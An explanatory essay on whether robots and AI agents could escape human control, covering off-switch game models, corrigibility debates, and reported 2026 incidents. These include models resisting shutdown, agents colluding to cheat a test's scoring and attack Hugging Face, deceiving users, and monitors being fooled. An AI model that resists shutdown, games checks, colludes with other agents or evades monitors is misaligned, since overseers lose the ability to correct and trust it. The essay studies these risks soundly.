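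Human drivers do this too. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that nudges into a lane so that the cars already there slow down. This kind of influence can benefit everyone, as when the car backs up to let somebody through. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) reports that such influence made the cars more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The other drivers can still brake, steer and refuse to give way, but they lose some of their say over who goes first. They may not notice this loss, because each of them made a reasonable decision to brake.

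### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues described mathematically how forecasts can influence their own outcomes, which they called *performative prediction*. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of house price estimates by the property website Zillow, which affect what buyers pay. Some forecasts are useful because they help prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors, who forecast illness partly so that they can prevent it. Similarly, a robot can forecast a collision and brake to avoid it.

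Perdomo and colleagues' main concept is *performative stability*. A forecast is stable if it matches the outcomes that follow when people or machines act on it, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains. Let D(f) be the share of pedestrians who step aside for delivery robots when the robots act on the forecast that a share f will do so. The forecast is stable if:

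D(f) = f

There may be more than one stable forecast. If the robots predict that 90 percent of people will step aside, they drive straight ahead, and perhaps 90 percent do step aside. If they predict 10 percent, they steer around people, and perhaps only 10 percent move. People make way far more often under the first forecast, but both forecasts are accurate, so retraining on new recordings would confirm whichever one the company started with.

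Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, however strongly the forecasts influence the events, but shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. A company that reports 90 percent accuracy may therefore have achieved it partly by causing the behaviour it forecast. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should stay involved with such systems instead of looking for a stable forecast. In the delivery example, the town council could decide who gives way and require the robots to drive accordingly.

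People may also adjust their bodies to suit a model. In the cursor experiment, people's arms relaxed when the cursor showed their intentions, and Horowitz and colleagues think people were adapting to the stiffness that the program assumed. The evidence for this is thin, because their arms relaxed by about 0.3 newtons per centimetre at both of the stiffness values the program used.

### The off-switch game

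Even a robot designed to give people what they want may expect to do this better if they can't stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine when this happens. In their model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much it is worth to a person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. It chooses the option it expects to be best for the person, with switching off worth zero.

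Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A person who knows whether the action is good will approve it if it is and press the switch if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by deferring because the person's answer gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

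A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 whether it acts or defers. If it also expects the person to press the switch by mistake one time in ten, it expects only 9 from deferring, so it acts without asking. If the true odds are still 0.6 and 0.4, the person gets an average of 2 from this robot. A less confident robot that deferred would have given them an average of 5, even with their mistakes.

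The table shows how the robot's choice changes with its confidence.

| Probability the robot gives to the action being good | Acts without asking | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If g is the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the person decides wrongly, waiting is worth 10g − 10e and acting is worth 20g − 10. When the action is more likely good than bad, the robot therefore defers only if:

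e < 1 − g

The person's chance of making a mistake has to be lower than the robot's estimate of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

This is the best support for step 3 so far, because it combines speed with prediction. When a robot learns more about what people want, g rises. If it also gives them only 200 milliseconds to judge each proposal, they will make more mistakes, which raises e. The robot could still have a reason to defer after either change alone, but the two together remove that reason.

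The robot may also be able to forecast the person's answer. Suppose it guesses correctly, with probability c, whether an informed person would approve, and acts only when it expects approval. In the original example, this is worth:

0.6 × c × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − c) × (−10) = 10c − 4

Asking earns the robot 6 points, which is 10 × (1 − c) more than it would expect from acting without asking, where c is the chance that its guess is right. The gain is 1 point if its guesses are right 90 percent of the time and 0.1 if they are right 99 percent of the time. If waiting for an answer loses it more points than this, the robot will stop asking.

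But these forecasts are about what people want, not how they will move. A robot can use goal inference to work out that someone is reaching for a cup, but not whether they would mind if the robot moved the table.

The game also treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same choice, although they differ greatly in practice. A robot that pours tea without asking is still under control if the person can stop it halfway.

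### Objections and replies

In the basic game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A robot that can learn people's wishes by watching them will eventually have learned all it can, and then has no more reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may avoid being switched off now so that it can act on what it learns later. This objection applies to any machine that gets better at predicting people by observing them.

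One reply is that a robot that had really learned what people want would do it, so people would no longer need the switch. According to Arbital, this is true only if the robot's way of learning leads to the right answer, which nobody knows how to ensure. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but certain that it should make paperclips, so people's answers can correct only the colour.

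Neither side of that exchange explains why the robot should hear the answer correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this problem with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking gains only half a point. If the assistant misheard her answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, it would do better not to ask. Neth also argues that an AI might not value information at all. For instance, its designers might have made it especially averse to bad outcomes, and new evidence can mislead. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules like these, though nothing in the design of current systems obviously matches them.

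Sometimes the robot knows things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works properly on either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the person knows which version they have, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

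| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve only when they have the new version, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. In the best plan, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though both players want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

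Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never has to ask. For a robot, that would mean knowing the person's wishes as well as what its cameras can see. Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often. In this model, people get better results but have less say, a trade-off that AI leaders argued about in November 2026.

Knowledge about a person can also make shutdown more reliable. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should, under certain conditions. The assistant must know what the person has observed, so that it can interpret a shutdown request correctly. It must also be able to control its own shutdown, and the person must never request one needlessly.

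These results all assume that the robot is trying to measure the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error makes the robot count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, the robot causes a loss of 50 points and ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that the action is excellent. The average loss across all cases is 2.5 points, which is more than the robot could ever gain. If a robot shuts down only when it agrees with the instruction, people can't stop it when they disagree with it, which is when they need the off switch.

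Carey proposes making the robot obey the switch without weighing up whether to. In the same example, people can then gain an average of 0.9 points, because a faulty robot shuts down and does no harm. Engineers would have to verify only one small part of the program instead of everything the robot has learned about human wishes. But if the rest of the program still pursues the wrong goal, the robot may avoid any situation in which someone could press the switch, which would bring back the losses.

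*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes closing this gap by giving the robot several goals in strict order. The robot considers its task only after satisfying its goals about shutdown and tampering. Even if it were 99.9 percent sure that a person wanted their tea, it would have to stop pouring when they pressed the button.

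## What else would have to be true for robots to escape human direction?

A robot could forecast every movement in a room, respond within 20 milliseconds and still stop whenever someone told it to. For robots to escape human direction for good, and not just for the length of one movement, four other conditions would probably have to hold:

- The robots, or the programs that run them, have aims that conflict with human direction.
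- They can plan well enough to get round people's attempts to stop them.
- Many machines act together.
- They can get power, repairs and new machines without people's consent.

(Gradual disempowerment is a different route, since people could lose influence even if every robot obeyed every order.)

The best-known researchers who worry about losing control are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI. The sceptics include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The two sides disagree most about whether a capable machine would have any reason to resist people, and whether people would ever give it the means to do so.

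### A reason to resist

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a robot with the harmless goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering a cup and nothing for anything else. There is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, with a 1 percent chance of spilling the coffee in the process. It can expect 0.95 points if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. In general:

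gain from disabling the switch = chance that someone switches the robot off − chance that disabling the switch ruins the task

A program that only maximises its points will disable the switch whenever doing so earns it more points. The robot in the off-switch game could have a reason to defer because it was unsure what the person wanted, but this program has no such uncertainty. The same applies to almost any other goal, because a machine that has been switched off can rarely achieve anything.

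In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for power. In their view, evolution gave that drive to humans and other social animals, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Russell replied in a public exchange that year that the coffee robot needs no such drive, hatred or survival instinct to resist being switched off. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards or a way to add more.

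Russell seems to be right that resistance doesn't require an instinct. The remaining disagreement is about how well safeguards would work. If the designers subtract a full point for touching the switch, the robot never gains by disabling it. But the robot might also avoid everyone who could stop it by taking a longer corridor. Even if that adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a spill, the robot still gains 0.03 points, because nobody thought to penalise the detour. LeCun could reply that people would notice the detour and correct it, as they do with other faulty products. That would work for a robot fetching coffee, but correction would come too late for a machine whose first serious mistake is irreversible.

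Hinton expects AI agents to develop the same kind of subgoals. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that capable agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doubted that people could keep them submissive. He suggested giving them something like a mother's concern for her baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, in which AI systems can act only to complete the objectives people give them. Their actions would also be limited by built-in guardrails, such as submission to humans and empathy. Bengio has similarly warned that companies racing for dominance could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Fortune reports.

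AI models don't add up points for coffee as they work, so we also need evidence about how they behave. Google DeepMind researchers found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance stopped when they stated clearly that accepting shutdown came first. But in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording may explain part of the difference, since models in that study were sensitive to how strong and clear the instruction was.

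The DeepMind result is evidence against a survival instinct, as LeCun would expect. It also fits Russell's argument fairly well, because the model resisted in order to complete its task.

### Planning an escape

General-purpose language models can now control robot arms without special training for each task, and they are improving quickly. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested several of them on tasks such as stacking bowls, sorting objects and putting the cap on a pen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from about three months earlier. Language models can also pursue a goal for a long time. In incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, its models each worked on one task for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Such a planner can run in a data centre and send instructions to many robots, so it doesn't have to fit inside one.

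Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more intelligence would give machines a decisive advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both tasks depend on circumstances that nobody can fully observe. Long-term plans to escape human control would presumably face the same limits, and the people trying to prevent an escape could also use AI.

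Robots would also need more basic abilities, such as recognising what is around them. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that one recent model controlling a real robot never recognised a baby doll as a doll, or even as something shaped like a person. A robot with such poor perception would have trouble finding a charger in an unfamiliar building, and even more trouble defending it.

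But a robot might escape without forecasting better than a team of experts could, because it would only have to get past the people on duty, who may be bored or overworked. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI models undermined human oversight. Careless and overly trusting evaluators contributed as much to this as the models' skill, as Bainbridge's work on plant operators would suggest. Poor perception is also a weak long-term defence, because the same models are improving fast.

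Planning ability therefore looks like the easiest of the four conditions to meet. It is also the one companies are deliberately working towards, because a robot is more useful if it can get around unexpected obstacles. But a person trying to stop the robot can be an obstacle to its task, just as a locked door can.

### Acting together

People can usually deal with one machine that resists them, and can use other machines to do it. This defence fails if the other machines join the resistance. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's software agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI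 risks. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study which found that chatbots would defy orders and deceive users when asked to delete another model.

Each incident at Anthropic, by contrast, involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and none of the copies tried to coordinate with other agents. Evidently, models that go beyond their bounds don't automatically cooperate. OpenAI's agents could also exchange messages through a shared computer system, while robots from competing manufacturers may have no common channel. Operators could cut a fleet off from its network, and any robot whose model runs on remote computers would then lose its planner.

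Machines can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose three monitoring programs watch a robot, and each misses a dangerous action 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If three monitoring programs each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same action is one in a million. If they are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is one in a hundred. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed its most serious incident, because that monitor would have accepted the model's reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated. Other monitors would have caught it. A company that uses machines to guard machines therefore has a good reason to choose guards that work in different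 ways, although buying one model for everything would be cheaper.

### Power, repair and new bodies

Robots wear out, and a fleet that people stopped repairing would shrink:

working robots = starting number × (1 − share that breaks each week)^weeks

If 10,000 robots went without repairs and 2 percent of those still working broke each week, about 3,500 would still work after a year and 1,200 after two. Electricity would be a problem much sooner, since most humanoids need charging within hours. To keep running without people's consent, the robots would have to secure power stations and spare parts, and eventually the mines and factories that supply the parts.

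Brooks has long argued that physical machines spread more slowly than people expect. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he points out that new hardware costs a lot and that owners keep old hardware for decades. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that training on videos won't make humanoids dexterous, because videos don't record touch. Repair work needs this dexterity. Robots' rapid progress on household and precision tasks in 2026 makes his view of their dexterity less certain, but being able to do a task like folding towels doesn't enable a robot to run a mine.

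This argument is strongest if machines have to build their own bodies, but they may not have to, because people already build robots, charge them and connect them to networks. A hostile program that gained access to a manufacturer's update system could control thousands of robots without building any. It could also pay people to do physical work or trick them into doing it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks films have misled people into assuming that an AI takeover requires robots, since some of the most destructive people in history gained power mainly by persuading others.

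However, people could stop building and charging the machines once they noticed. A stolen fleet would be very dangerous for a few hours or days, but to keep control for longer, the program would have to keep the people who supply it unaware or unable to refuse. It is more plausible that they would be unable to refuse if people depended on the machines, for example if cutting power to a fleet also cut power to hospitals.

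### Would people hand over that much?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine's power depends on what people allow it to do as well as on its abilities. They give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, not put it in charge of a factory. A machine would have to perform well in many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

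This is how careful organisations introduce new technology, but it works only if a machine's behaviour in small jobs reliably predicts its behaviour in large ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not predict misbehaviour as severe as that in its 2026 incidents. Its models had misbehaved in similar but milder ways before, and the company had described this publicly. So the tests did reveal the tendency, but not how much harm it could do in an unfamiliar situation.

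At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Companies whose robots pause for human approval would face the same pressure. In Handelsblatt's *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), Russell proposed requiring companies to prove that superintelligent AI is safe and benefits people, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Bengio similarly warned in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

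Narayanan and Kapoor say that some industries race to cut safety, but not all. In the self-driving car industry, companies with poor safety records have tended to lose out. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. Customers and regulators could see what had happened and who was responsible.

Both accounts are probably right about different markets. A robot that injures a customer will cost its maker sales. But the commercial penalty is much weaker if removing a check saves money every day and causes a disaster once in ten years, or if the buyer is an army that fears losing a war more than it fears an accident. Competition is therefore most likely to lead makers to remove checks where their absence does little visible harm at first.

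Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He was speaking in the lectures that Hinton organises in Toronto. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. A sceptic could answer that the US military is hard to stop because it has bases, fuel, supply lines and more than a million people who follow orders. AI systems would need some equivalent, and three years is a short time to get it unless governments and companies provide most of it.

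Since lasting escape needs all four conditions, it may seem very unlikely. If each had a one in five chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four would be:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

This is less than one in 600. But the conditions are not independent, because a machine that resists people and plans well could also try to recruit other machines and secure power. If conflicting aims had the same one in five chance, and each further condition had an even chance once the earlier ones were met, the overall chance would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in 40. The numbers are invented, but comparing them shows how much the risk depends on whether a machine can turn intelligence into power. Russell and Hinton think it can, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent it.

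### From software agents to robots

Recent evidence on these conditions comes mostly from software agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers. In June 2026, METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

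The attack on Hugging Face a month later was far larger than anything sceptics might have called a laboratory curiosity. But according to Greenblatt, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how their test was scored so they could trick the scoring program, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had misread evidence that they were attacking real systems, but had pursued no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

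These findings partly support both sides. Capable systems broke through limits without anyone giving them a hostile purpose, as Russell and Hinton warned, but showed no sign of a general drive for power, as LeCun and other sceptics would expect. The lack of such a drive does not reduce the damage to a company whose systems are attacked. But a machine that resists control only to finish a task may stop resisting once the task is done, so the incidents are much better evidence for temporary losses of control than for permanent ones.

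None of this required the agents to predict anyone's movements or act within a quarter of a second. The activity at OpenAI went on for days, and Anthropic took from January to August to discover one of its incidents. People had time to intervene but didn't know they needed to, much like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. Russell asked in November who stays in control as agents gain autonomy. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) pointed to the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the answer may be no one. Neither company was in control during the incidents, but both investigated them and changed how they work, so that answer goes too far.

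A robot differs from a software agent in ways that mostly help people. An agent can act on computers in several countries within seconds, while a robot has to travel, and somebody may see it leave the building. But if a robot crushes someone's hand, nobody can undo the injury, whereas a company can restore deleted files from a backup.

Few shutdown tests have used physical robots. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown after seeing a person press the stop button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten real trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent. Telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

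The model could resist because the button worked through code that the model could change. An industrial emergency stop normally cuts power to the motors through separate safety circuits, so the program that plans the robot's movements cannot prevent the shutdown. The robot dog shows that a language model may resist shutdown when it controls a body, but a robot's designers can make such resistance ineffective. A separate circuit is less helpful when nobody is near enough to press the button, as with a large fleet that a company directs from a distance.

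A robot that receives a remote stop order also has to determine whether the order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that when software agents could check who had sent a shutdown request, they failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of requests, depending on the setting. If a fleet of 10,000 robots behaved the same way, 80 to 360 would keep moving after an order to stop. One model's failure rate was 11.7 percent with the check and 47.5 percent without it. The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests without the check were generally also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Making robots more obedient to everyone is therefore not a solution, because a hospital can't use delivery robots that halt whenever a prankster tells them to.

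Safety training in software may also carry over poorly to robots. Sun and colleagues found that six models that refused 72 percent of harmful requests in text refused only 18 percent when they controlled a real robot's movements. A robot that carries out a harmful instruction is still under somebody's direction, so this is evidence about misuse, not escape. But if training to refuse harm can weaken when a model controls a robot, engineers shouldn't assume that training to accept shutdown will remain effective.

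All these rates could be misleading as forecasts. *The Law of Stop* notes that shutdown experiments use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how often resistance occurs in ordinary use. The rates could be too low, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or too high, because an artificial dilemma may provoke resistance that would hardly ever arise in ordinary use.

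Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would forbid the company's AI from resisting correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The AI would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop it from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot" and said the company would use the code to train its models after a public consultation. The draft is meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

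For the coffee robot, such a rule would remove the advantage of disabling the switch, because a delivery made that way would count as a failure. It would also cover the detour through the empty corridor, which a penalty for touching the switch would miss. But the model would have to recognise the detour as a way of resisting shutdown, and Microsoft can't guarantee that by writing the rule down. A robot maker who adopted the same rule would still need a stop circuit that the model can't override.
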